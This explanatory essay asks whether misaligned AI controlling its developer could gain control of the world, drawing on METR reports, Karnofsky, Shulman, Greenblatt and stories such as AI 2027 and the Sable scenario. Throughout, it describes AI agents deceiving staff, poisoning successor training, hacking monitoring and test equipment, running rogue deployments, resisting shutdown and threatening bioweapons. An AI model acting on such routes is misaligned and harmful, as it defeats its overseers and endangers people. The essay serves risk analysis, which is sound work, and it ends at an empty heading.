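# Whether control of one AI developer could extend to control of the wider world

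## What does it mean for an AI to control the company that built it?

An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Training a model takes many chips running for weeks or months. The chips and their running time are called compute. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. For some years people mostly used these models to get answers in a chat window. Developers now also connect them to software, accounts and other tools so that they can carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. A model working this way is called an agent.

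Much of the work AI agents do is building AI inside the company that trained them, so some researchers worry that a developer's agents could end up running the developer. The worry is about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend. The most serious outcome is takeover, in which AI systems gain power over humanity as a whole and people cannot take it back. Control of one company falls far short of that, but how far depends a good deal on what "control of the company" means, because the phrase covers quite different things. To tell them apart, it helps to assume, for the sake of argument, that the AI wants power, and to ask what power it would actually have in each case.

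### Why the newest models work inside the company first

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) excludes systems still under development, because an internally deployed system is already doing useful work.

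Internal use comes first partly because a company has a model before it can sell it, and there is little point in leaving the model idle while the release is being prepared. But there is also a stronger incentive. Stix and colleagues point out that the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company is that of its AI researchers. A model that can do some of their work helps the company build the next model sooner, so whoever is ahead tends to get further ahead. Stix and colleagues think developers may therefore come to keep their best systems from customers, possibly for as long as those systems are in use. In July 2026, only Anthropic itself could use its most capable model, though not necessarily for this reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "Model 2" and rates it slightly above the company's Mythos 5 overall.

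An internal model also has wider permissions. Customers get a model that will refuse harmful requests and has filters and usage limits. Inside the company, Kwon and Casper write, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and a system may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. A public chatbot can't do these things on the company's servers. So if an AI took control of its developer, it would probably start from the internal copies.

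### Four kinds of control

An AI might control the company's computers, its research and successor models, what its customers receive, or the decisions of its managers and directors. It could control any one of these without the others, though stories about AI tend to combine them.

AI agents could control some of a company's computers without controlling anything else there. For example, a few agents might start extra copies of themselves on the company's chips without anyone noticing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls this a rogue deployment, which its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. These agents would not influence the company's next model or its products, and staff could switch off the extra copies if they found them.

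Control over research could look entirely legitimate. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a later Apollo report, describes how an agent assigned to prepare training data could poison that data, or the reward models that score a model's answers during training, so that the successor is misaligned too. The agent would need only the machines it already has permission to use, and today's customers would see no difference. If each generation did the same to the next, and each was more capable than the last, the result would be what Pistillo and colleagues call a "misalignment cycle". But they also note that developers have no clear method yet for training a model that reliably pursues the goals they intend, and an agent trying to plant its own goals in a successor may well run into the same problem. Making the successor misaligned in some way is probably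 easier, but that does not obviously serve the agent.

An AI agent could control what customers receive if it maintained the standing instructions sent to the model with every customer's request. For example, it could change them so that the product steers people towards one supplier's software. It would need no access to the weights or to any training run, but it would lose its influence as soon as somebody rewrote the text. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, since choices made inside the company determine which products exist later and when. An AI that controlled research would therefore probably gain control over products too, after a delay, whereas editing the instructions would not give an agent comparable control over research.

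An AI needs no technical access to control managers and directors. Stix and colleagues quote Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on his new way of working: "I think with AI and work with my colleagues". There is nothing sinister in that, but an executive who accepted nearly everything a model advised would have given it control of the budget, hiring and contracts through a chat window. The model would still have no machines of its own, and the engineers could replace it the following week.

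An AI-controlled developer is one whose own AI systems make its important decisions in practice, whether or not the staff know it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole on formal and real authority: when one party prepares the options and recommendations, the party with the right to approve them tends to ratify what it is given, so a board could keep all its legal powers and still decide very little.

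"An AI" is also a simplification. A developer runs thousands of agents at once, many of them copies of the same model, and "the AI" could control the company only if enough of them acted together. Copies with the same goals might do so, but agents working on separate tasks for separate teams might not.

### How much agents already do

In a report published in November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to internal agents. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing the work and making the decisions. Their main figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company published these measures on 17 September and that other developers could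 also adopt them.

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Claude, the company's model, "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. On a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, "lead" means that agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct the course and approve the output. More than 90% of the work was at or above the next level down, "AI collaborates", where agents do large pieces under close direction and people make the decisions and put the pieces together. Anthropic rated none of the work it measured as fully autonomous. At OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues report, the research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour by November.

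The companies reported these figures themselves, and the 26% depends on where Anthropic draws the line between "collaborates" and "leads". Still, it would take a lot of relabelling to get from under 1% to 26% in six months. It is harder to tell how much these figures have to do with control. An agent that writes most of the code to somebody else's specification controls rather little. The share of work that agents lead is better evidence of control, because an agent working from a high-level request makes the smaller choices along the way.

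Pistillo and colleagues infer from company reports that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. At Anthropic, automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 of them, which is 0.0001% of the total or less. OpenAI's reports imply between 0.001% and 0.01% for its coding agents. These figures count only dedicated safety review, so they leave out, for example, an engineer who reads an agent's code before accepting it. The Anthropic numbers also cover only its most-used internal platform. The figures therefore show that hardly anyone reads agent activity to check whether the agent is misbehaving, though people may see some of it for other reasons.

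Companies have handed decision-making over to AI less than any other part of their work. People still set the broad direction of research and make the decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to undo. At a developer, these include whether to pay for a very large training run, whether to deploy a model (to customers or inside the company) and whether to loosen the oversight of agents. Pistillo and colleagues place such decisions with chief executives, chief scientists, the officers responsible for the company's safety policy, and safety and security committees. It is less clear which of these decisions will stay with people. Anthropic has said that it is considering requiring human approval of "certain decisions" as agents take on more work, but it has not yet named them.

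AI companies are under pressure to give up more control. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, so each remaining human step delays the work that follows, and a company that removes the step moves faster than one that keeps it. In one Anthropic project, the agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful task left for humans was setting the direction. Human approval can also become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. They don't report how often people would have chosen that option anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the 86% was due to the agent.

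They expect the handoff to be complete in 2027 or 2028, with no human left in the process, and they base this on the companies' own forecasts. Anthropic is more cautious in *When AI builds itself*, writing that an AI that designs and develops its own successor without people is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

### What agents could take without permission

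Companies granted all of that authority on purpose, whereas METR investigated what agents could take for themselves. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and oversaw them, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four, which omits some non-public details at the companies' request.

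METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. On means, METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They did markedly worse on tasks that called for strategic judgement, stealth or a good model of an adversary. The evidence on motive is mixed. Faced with hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

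The conclusion was that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. That is, the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

Of the four kinds of control, this finding concerns control of computers, and a weak form of it. In early 2026, agents could perhaps have controlled a few machines for as long as nobody looked hard. The finding is much less informative about an agent that skews research or advice while staying within its permissions, since such an agent has no hidden deployment to find. The agents' weakness at strategy and stealth would presumably have hampered that too.

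METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In early December its home page featured no second edition, but it did feature newer work, including a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most relevant of the later assessments is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers only Anthropic and from which the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A small team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending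 on how one treats the benchmarks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. A different finding is more useful for the question of control. As Globaia summarises it, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. That is in slight tension with claims that a handoff is nearing completion, though "leading" a task never meant doing it without people.

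On the same day, METR published a second document about Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. They call their review relatively lightweight. None of these documents repeats the four-company exercise, so the best public assessment of rogue deployments still describes the models of early 2026.

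### What the company does not have

If an AI securely held all four kinds of control, it would have the company's powers, which are limited. An AI developer governs no territory. Its offices and data centres are subject to the law of the state they stand in, and that state's police can enter them with a warrant. It has security guards but no armed force. It does not own the factories that make its chips. Even Google, which designs some of its own chips, relies on other firms to manufacture them, and most of the world's advanced chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC. A developer's authority over other people comes mostly from its contracts with employees, suppliers and customers. Its board can dismiss a chief executive or commit billions of dollars to a data centre, but it cannot levy a tax, pass a law or order a rival to stop training models.

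## How does the argument get from one company to the whole world?

Getting from a company's limited powers to control of the world takes several more claims. People who make the argument rarely list them, but most versions need these five premises:

1. Misaligned AI systems gain control of a developer.
2. The developer has means of influence outside itself, such as its products, money and contracts.
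3. The AI systems turn this influence into power that they would keep even if they lost the company.
4. They do so before other people notice and act.
5. Their power ends up greater than everyone else's combined.

An AI could have influence without lasting power. It could run a rich and popular company for years and still lose everything if the police seized its data centres. Lasting power also doesn't imply more power than everyone else combined. North Korea's government is very hard to remove, but it could not defeat the rest of the world. Most authors argue for one or two of the premises and assume the others.

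### Could AI systems outnumber everyone else?

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues for the most ambitious premise, that AI could overpower all of humanity. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. He assumes that they want to do this and that they cooperate, and he leaves the reasons for other essays. He thinks the danger does not depend on an AI being far more intelligent than any human, which is what earlier writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had mostly imagined. If AI could do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, it might win by sheer numbers.

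The numbers are large because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. A company that has just finished training therefore has enough chips to run a great many copies:

copies running for a year = training compute ÷ compute one copy uses in a year

Researchers measure compute in FLOP, or single arithmetical operations. In his footnotes Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ FLOP to train the model and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run one copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy uses 3.15 × 10²¹ FLOP a year, and the formula gives:

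10³⁰ ÷ (3.15 × 10²¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸

That is about 300 million copies, more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. (If the training run took only three months, the same chips could run four times as many copies at once.) Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run on fewer.

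Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the human brain as a guide to how much compute human-level AI would need. Karnofsky chose values for AI arriving around 2036. He assumes that running the AI takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and that training it takes ten times her central estimate of the compute available by then. Both choices raise the count, though he notes that her central assumptions, under which such AI arrives later, would give an even higher one.

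Anthropic's 30,000 simultaneous agents in 2026 amount to one for every 10,000 of Karnofsky's copies, or six for every million people of working age. Most of the gap comes from the size of the training run. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less than Karnofsky assumed. With that figure, and the same estimate of the compute needed to run each copy, his formula gives about 160,000 copies. Anthropic's 30,000 is not so far from this, especially as the company also needs chips for customers and experiments. So the formula gives a sensible answer for today, and the 300 million depends on a forecast that training runs will keep growing.

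Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would come around 2030, well before Karnofsky's date. But one critic of the essay calculated that such a run would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output. Even if the price of compute halves every two and a half to four years, the run would still cost roughly one to two trillion dollars in 2030. The number of agents, however, can grow faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general.

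A head count also doesn't measure ability. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this ratio measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. Karnofsky's copies are each as good as a highly paid professional, but many of the agents in these figures are not.

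It is less clear that the number of copies would decide the outcome. The same critic asks what a company would do with hundreds of millions of new workers who all arrived within a year. Somebody would have to find them useful tasks and stop them getting in each other's way, and new drugs and machines would still need trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing. The critic still finds a takeover plausible and thinks the argument never needed so many copies. That seems right, since even a few million tireless experts working together would be alarming. But the copies would all be in data centres, and other people would still own the land, factories and weapons.

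Karnofsky's case is strongest if AI systems everywhere join the takeover, including the ones people rely on for help. For that reason, he does not think a balance of power between companies would protect anyone. But if only one developer's models were misaligned, its rivals' models might well oppose them.

### Power that would outlast the company

Karnofsky accepts that people could drastically reduce the number of AI systems by attacking a few large data centres, though he doubts that this would save them for long. So he adds a stage in which the AI systems acquire an "AI headquarters", meaning property they control where they can safely run servers and factories. Human allies could rent the servers and buy the land in their own names, for money, under threat or because they expected the AI to win. Alternatively, the AI systems could exploit security holes in the company's servers and fake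 their work, so that managers thought the agents were making money while they used the server farm as their headquarters.

Agents that faked work in this way would in effect control the developer's computers. But they would lose a headquarters on the company's own servers if they lost the company. They would still have to send money out, buy property elsewhere and get it running before anyone looked closely. Karnofsky covers these steps in a few sentences and admits that the sketch is speculative.

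The researcher Carl Shulman, whom Karnofsky thanks for discussing the essay, described the steps in more detail in a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In his account, AI systems could first hack the computers used to train models, monitor them and test them for deception, or leave weaknesses in software that the company had asked them to write. They could then alter the checks while the staff went on getting good reports. They would not need to escape, and because giant server farms are few and their locations are known, Shulman thinks the AI systems might prefer to stay hidden and let humanity go on supplying whatever they needed.

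The next step depends on how long the AI systems wait. If they wait long enough, people build the means of takeover for them. Governments that distrust each other automate their factories and then their armies for fear of falling behind, and eventually the armies stop obeying. But the AI systems might not have that long, because someone could discover them or a newer model with other goals could replace them. If they moved early, they would have few machines of their own, so Shulman looks for methods that mostly need knowledge. They could steal money by hacking, as North Korea does, and hire people with it. He grants that tens of billions of stolen dollars would not build a national army. He puts more weight on the threat of a biological weapon, which needs less heavy equipment than other weapons of mass destruction. That threat might make a government that discovered the AI systems hesitate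 to destroy their data centres.

This "isn't enough to takeover everything", Shulman says, but it would hold off many countermeasures. The AI could use the time to bargain, for example by offering advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind in return for workers and server farms. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robots. Shulman answered that each government might fear that another would take the deal if it refused. He compared the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which most of the fighters were local people with their own quarrel with the Aztecs, who gradually lost their independence as well. (Smallpox also helped the Spanish a great deal, so alliances are only part of the explanation.)

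Shulman defends the premise that AI could turn a foothold into lasting power more fully than the other accounts do. But he assumes the foothold, and it is much larger than a single developer. He told Patel that in this scenario "all the AIs in the world have been subverted". If one developer's models were misaligned and the others were not, a government facing a threat or an offer could ask another company's models for help.

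Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave a similar list of paths in early 2025. AI far beyond human ability might invent weapons that nobody could resist, or might persuade people to act wildly against their own interests, though he was unsure whether anything could be that persuasive. AI closer to the human level might escape, build enough industry to do without most people and then kill them with biological weapons. Or it might take over robot armies that rival states had built against each other. In the path he thought perhaps the most plausible, AI systems behave well, falsify safety research results and wait until people have given them everything they need. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, tells a story of this kind.

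On the patient path, people turn the AI's influence into lasting power. The deception starts in the company, but the factories and armies belong to others who trust the company's models. The AI would not have to conquer anyone until very late, if at all, but its deception would have to go undetected for years. The quicker paths need much more force. Greenblatt acknowledges considerable disagreement about how far thinking alone would help an AI take over, and it is hard to see how evidence from current agents could settle it.

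### Is the company a better prize than escape?

According to an argument from 2026, a power-seeking AI model would do better to take control of its developer than to escape. Many discussions of AI takeover focus on escape, in which a model copies its weights to machines outside the company and finds enough compute there to keep running. An escaped copy would have to steal or rent that compute while people hunted for it. A model in control of its developer would already have chips, money to hire people and a great deal of private information about users, some of which it could use for blackmail. It could also send malicious code to the governments, armies and most large companies that use the developer's products. The model could gain control of the company quietly, for instance by becoming the chief executive's most trusted adviser.

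The argument gives good reason to think that a developer has influence outside itself, but it is much weaker on how the model would keep any of that influence if it lost control of the company. It also goes too far in ranking developers above governments and security agencies in many respects on the grounds that developers have all the compute. Developers rent much of their compute from other firms, and a government can arrest a developer's managers, while a developer has no such power over government ministers.

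An escaped copy of the AI would be poor, but it would survive a raid on its developer. The company's wealth is more exposed to a raid because it is held in one name and largely at known addresses. An AI might try both to escape and to control the company. In Greenblatt's path to independent industry, a copy outside the company works with a copy inside it.

One reply to the 2026 argument is that nobody can steer a very large company. Its members and shareholders have some influence, but it is too big and disorderly for them to change its habits quickly, and an AI would presumably have the same trouble. Others respond that the trouble comes from human limits, because a chief executive can keep up with perhaps 150 people, while a model could have a copy in every team.

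Figures from 2026 partly support this response. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Where agents do most of the work, fewer people have to go along with a change of direction. But people can still control a company in which they do little of the work, as long as they keep making the main decisions, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still make those decisions at OpenAI.

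Size could also be a problem for the AI, because thousands of agents working on different tasks are themselves a very large organisation. Copies of one model may agree more easily than people do, but secretly running a company together would still be hard. The reply about size is weakest if the AI only wants the company's computers, since it could take those without changing anyone's habits.

### Would anyone notice in time?

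All of these paths require a period in which the people who could stop the AI fail to do so. Karnofsky expects warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, where people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. Shulman has a stronger reason for pessimism: the tools staff would use to notice the signs are on the hacked machines. Greenblatt worries that people would see the signs and explain them away, perhaps as a quirk of one company's training methods.

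Wilmers and colleagues found that even employees in non-technical jobs at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so employees have started building tools to keep track of the agents. If agents write those tools, Shulman's worry applies to the tools too.

But most of these are reasons why the developer might not notice. Banks, cloud providers, rival companies and intelligence agencies have their own computers and staff, and they could see an AI buying land or hiring people. According to METR, the agents of early 2026 could not have hidden a large rogue deployment even from their own company if the company had been actively looking. Later agents may be better at hiding one. Still, far more of the argument is about the routes to power than about showing that an AI could follow them without the outside world noticing.

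Several routes to lasting power can add up to a serious risk even if each is unlikely to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI in control of a developer has five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one works is 41%.

Now suppose that all five routes first need the same undetected period, and that the AI has a one in five chance of getting it. The chance that at least one route works is then 0.2 × 41%, or about 8%. Adding more routes no longer raises the total much. Ten routes would give 65% without the shared condition but only 13% with it, and the total could never exceed 20%, however many routes there were. Better detection makes every route less likely to work. Halving the chance of an undetected period would cut the 8% to 4%, while closing one of the five routes would cut it only to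 7%.

Real routes would affect one another. Some would help each other, as when stolen money pays the people who rent the servers. Others would interfere with each other. If one failed attempt alerted everybody and ended the rest, the AI would get only one try, and its chances would be 10% without the shared condition and 2% with it. Routes also differ in how long the AI would have to stay hidden. With Shulman's biological threat, it would have to hide only until it was ready to make the threat, while Greenblatt's patient path would require years of hiding, although people would be building its factories for it the whole time.

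## How do published takeover stories describe the spread?

Some writers have tried to show how control could spread from one company to the whole world by telling a story with dates and characters. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Much of it is about how fast AI improves and why its goals go wrong, but it also describes, in more detail than most arguments do, how an AI that already runs its developer comes to run governments, armies and factories.

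### The race ending of AI 2027

The developer is OpenBrain, an invented American company with a clear lead over its American rivals. By September 2027 its model, Agent-4, does most of the company's research and handles its cybersecurity. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research that could expose it, and somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which gives the government a place inside the company. At this point the AI does not yet have a role in government.

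In "AI 2027", the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, largely because a Chinese developer, DeepCent, is only two months behind. "AI 2027" also has a second ending, in which OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model and people keep control. Two members changing their votes could therefore have kept people in control.

In November, Agent-4 finishes its successor, Agent-5, and gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 learns from the company's messages and email what evidence would alarm the committee, and makes sure none appears. The committee gives Agent-5 more freedom to develop products, lobby the government and help the military with research and cyberattacks.

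In AI 2027, leading members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get access to Agent-5 in December 2027. Separate copies on secure machines handle classified matters. Officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day because it is the best employee they have ever had. It begins to slant its advice and broker favours, for instance by mentioning that a certain senator might support one politician's plans in return for help with her own. It could perhaps stage a coup, but people could probably still cut the power if they tried, so it prefers to work through existing institutions. AI 2027 calls this probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

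AI 2027 describes a scenario in which OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028. Agent-5 puts many people out of work, but its copies in government manage the change so well that people are happy to be replaced. It also convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons, and promises weapons that can resist them within months. Despite their discomfort, the generals take humans out of the loop. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

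Both countries then set up special economic zones, where the government waives its usual rules so that the AI can plan and build factories quickly. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs come for the high pay. Agent-5 directs these workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month and using most of their capacity to expand further.

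DeepCent's AI understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 their governments sign a treaty to end the arms build-up and replace both AIs with a single one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. International monitors watch the replacement, but Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. More zones open around the world. By 2030 the robots need the land where people live, and in the middle of the year Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities. Nearly everyone dies within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

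In *AI 2027*, the AI's spread involves hardly any force until the last few months. In December 2027, Agent-5 still depends on people for its electricity, its chips and every factory it plans to build. People lose the will to stop it around then, though they are still able to until after the robots arrive, perhaps a year or two later. The story's summary says that spreading the AI widely is not very difficult because the humans wanted to do it anyway.

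### Would a typical lobbyist be good enough?

Some readers will doubt that an AI could talk so many powerful people into so much. AI 2027 says it is uncertain whether even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could persuade any given person of anything, so the story leaves out that kind of persuasion. It also claims that the story would make sense as written if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. If that is right, an AI would need much less political skill than most people assume to extend its control from a company to a government.

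The claim is most convincing for the committee. Its members have already voted to carry on, nothing has gone visibly wrong since, and the Chinese are close behind. Persuading people to keep doing what they are already doing doesn't take great lobbying skill. However, the committee stays calm partly because Agent-5 has sabotaged the monitoring system, which lobbyists can't do.

Access to officials also seems plausible, though for a different reason. Agent-5 gets several hours a day with a senator, where a lobbyist might get half an hour, because it does her work better than her staff do. An AI that was brilliant at analysis but mediocre at politics would probably get the same hours. Officials also discount a lobbyist's advice because they know who pays the lobbyist, whereas the officials in the story believe that Agent-5 is working for them.

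But lobbyists have opponents, and often lose. In 2025 Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which would have spared developers many rules. That was a much smaller concession than waiving the usual rules for whole industrial zones, or letting weapons operate without human approval. In the story, Congress issues subpoenas in October 2027 and European leaders demand a pause, but neither gets in the way again. OpenBrain's American rivals push for regulation in July and then mostly disappear from the story. A typical lobbyist could not overcome all this opposition.

 

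The claim is weakest for 2028. In July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. By October, a fifth name AI as the country's most important problem. Reversing that opinion within about a year, while AI takes people's jobs, would take more political skill than any lobbyist or government has. Without that skill, the zones would open amid mass unemployment and an angry presidential election, which the race ending passes over. An AI with ordinary political skill might well achieve what the story describes up to December 2027, but it would probably have to wait much longer for its factories.

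### Other ways out of the company

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later described a route that relies more on the law. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the plotter is a human chief executive whose AIs are secretly loyal to him. This danger differs from misaligned AI, but the group points out that an AI exploiting its chief executive would look basically identical from the outside. The story's account of how company power becomes state power therefore applies to both.

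The spread begins with the government's fear of China. OpenBrain's AI and its oversight committee lobby for a single national project, and the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to give the rival developers' compute to OpenBrain. The rivals' chief executives are suspicious and get permission to audit OpenBrain's AI with their own models. The AI recognises the tests, hacks the testing equipment and passes.

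The Pentagon is reluctant to put this AI in charge of weapons, so it asks for simpler, specialised AIs. The company's AI writes these with hidden weaknesses that would let it take control. It also runs, or writes the code for, the ranking algorithms of most social media sites, and uses them to make the chief executive popular. A politician close to him wins the 2028 election and appoints him special adviser. He then replaces the President's other advisers with his own people, one at a time, and by this point he could probably stage a coup but doesn't need to.

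At nearly every step, the company gains power because the state uses its authority. A developer cannot order a rival to stop training models, but a president might be able to, in which case the developer has to persuade only the president. This is easier to believe than a company overpowering a government, but it depends on the company having a commanding lead, which the writers assume. They acknowledge that close rivals would make the takeover harder, and those rivals would also be lobbying the president.

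Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a very different story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the AI spreads mainly through sales and theft. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a developer called Galvanic tests its new model, Sable, on 200,000 chips overnight. While solving mathematical problems, Sable repeats certain thoughts so that further training will strengthen them in later copies. Galvanic then releases it to corporate customers. The copies on the customers' networks begin to cooperate. They steal the model weights and obtain 2,000 chips through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. That is 1% of the number used in the test, but enough to run one unmonitored copy that directs the others.

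Sable next breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, before that model is released to the public. This gives Sable access to ordinary people everywhere. Over the following months it earns money as a remote freelancer, runs scams, befriends lonely people, influences lobbyists and looks for ways into biological laboratories. It also sabotages rival developers, but cannot reach some military laboratories that have no outside network connection.

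Sable still needs people to keep the power stations and chip factories running. So it designs a virus that gives people cancer, and Sable-mini can work out a cure for each patient. The world uses all its AI chips to run Sable-mini. A tenth of the population dies within six months, and the shortage of workers ends any resistance to automation, which gives Sable control of the economy. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the AI gains control of the economy by being useful and kills people afterwards.

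The book gives Sable some abilities that current models lack, such as thinking as one mind across all its chips. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the group's 40-minute video version instead uses many separate copies that reason in words, to show that the danger may not depend on major changes in design. This makes Sable more like current models, but it also makes the spread harder to explain, because copies on different companies' networks would have to find and trust each other without anyone reading their messages.

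In another version, a foreign government hosts the AI. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks in his commentary *Thoughts on AI 2027* that Agent-4 would never stay passively in its data centre, if only because it would have read *AI 2027* and seen how easily the committee could shut it down. It would copy itself elsewhere and arrange for something bad to happen if the company switched it off. After a scandal it could campaign for legal personhood, and Harms expects that countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia would gladly host it in return for its help. This is close to the bargain Shulman described to Patel, except that the AI offers services and needs no biological threat.

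In "Big AI", a scenario in CFG's *The future of AI*, a few companies end up controlling the market without anyone plotting it. People come to use AI for most of daily life, crises over faked videos push the United States towards restricting models that anyone can download, and investors prefer closed systems. In one of the scenario's two endings, "silicon blackmail", even governments can no longer challenge these companies. The scenario concerns the power of companies, but a misaligned AI that gained control of one would inherit its position without having had to build it.

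| Story | First foothold outside | Who opens the door | What the AI still needs from people | When reversal becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Officials and generals who ask it for advice | The oversight committee, then the government and the military | Electricity, chips and factory workers, until robots replace them | Around December 2027, through trust; physically, after the robots arrive |
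| Chief executive story (AI Futures Project) | Rival developers' compute | The President, using emergency industrial powers | Presidential orders, military contracts, a friendly election winner | August 2027, before any spread, when the AIs become secretly loyal |
| Sable (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Corporate customers' networks | Galvanic's sales staff and customers, unknowingly | Workers to run infrastructure, until robots replace them | When Galvanic ignores the warning signs and Sable escapes |
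| Escape version (Harms) | Machines outside the company, then a host country | The AI itself, then a foreign government | A host, and human supporters in leading positions | Once the AI can influence the people meant to control it |
| "Big AI" (CFG) | Products people use every day | Customers, investors and regulators | Human oversight of its work | When governments can no longer challenge the companies |

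The last column shows that in several of these stories, the writers think the outcome is settled while the AI still has little or no power outside the company. In one, the chief executive has an "essentially winning position" before he has gained anything from the government. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, place the point of no return at the moment when Galvanic carries on despite the warnings. These writers expect a sufficiently capable AI to extend its control beyond the company next, and they do not expect it to fail. The stories mostly assume that control of a company is enough to get control of the world, so they do little to address doubts about it.

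### Disputes about the politics and the factories

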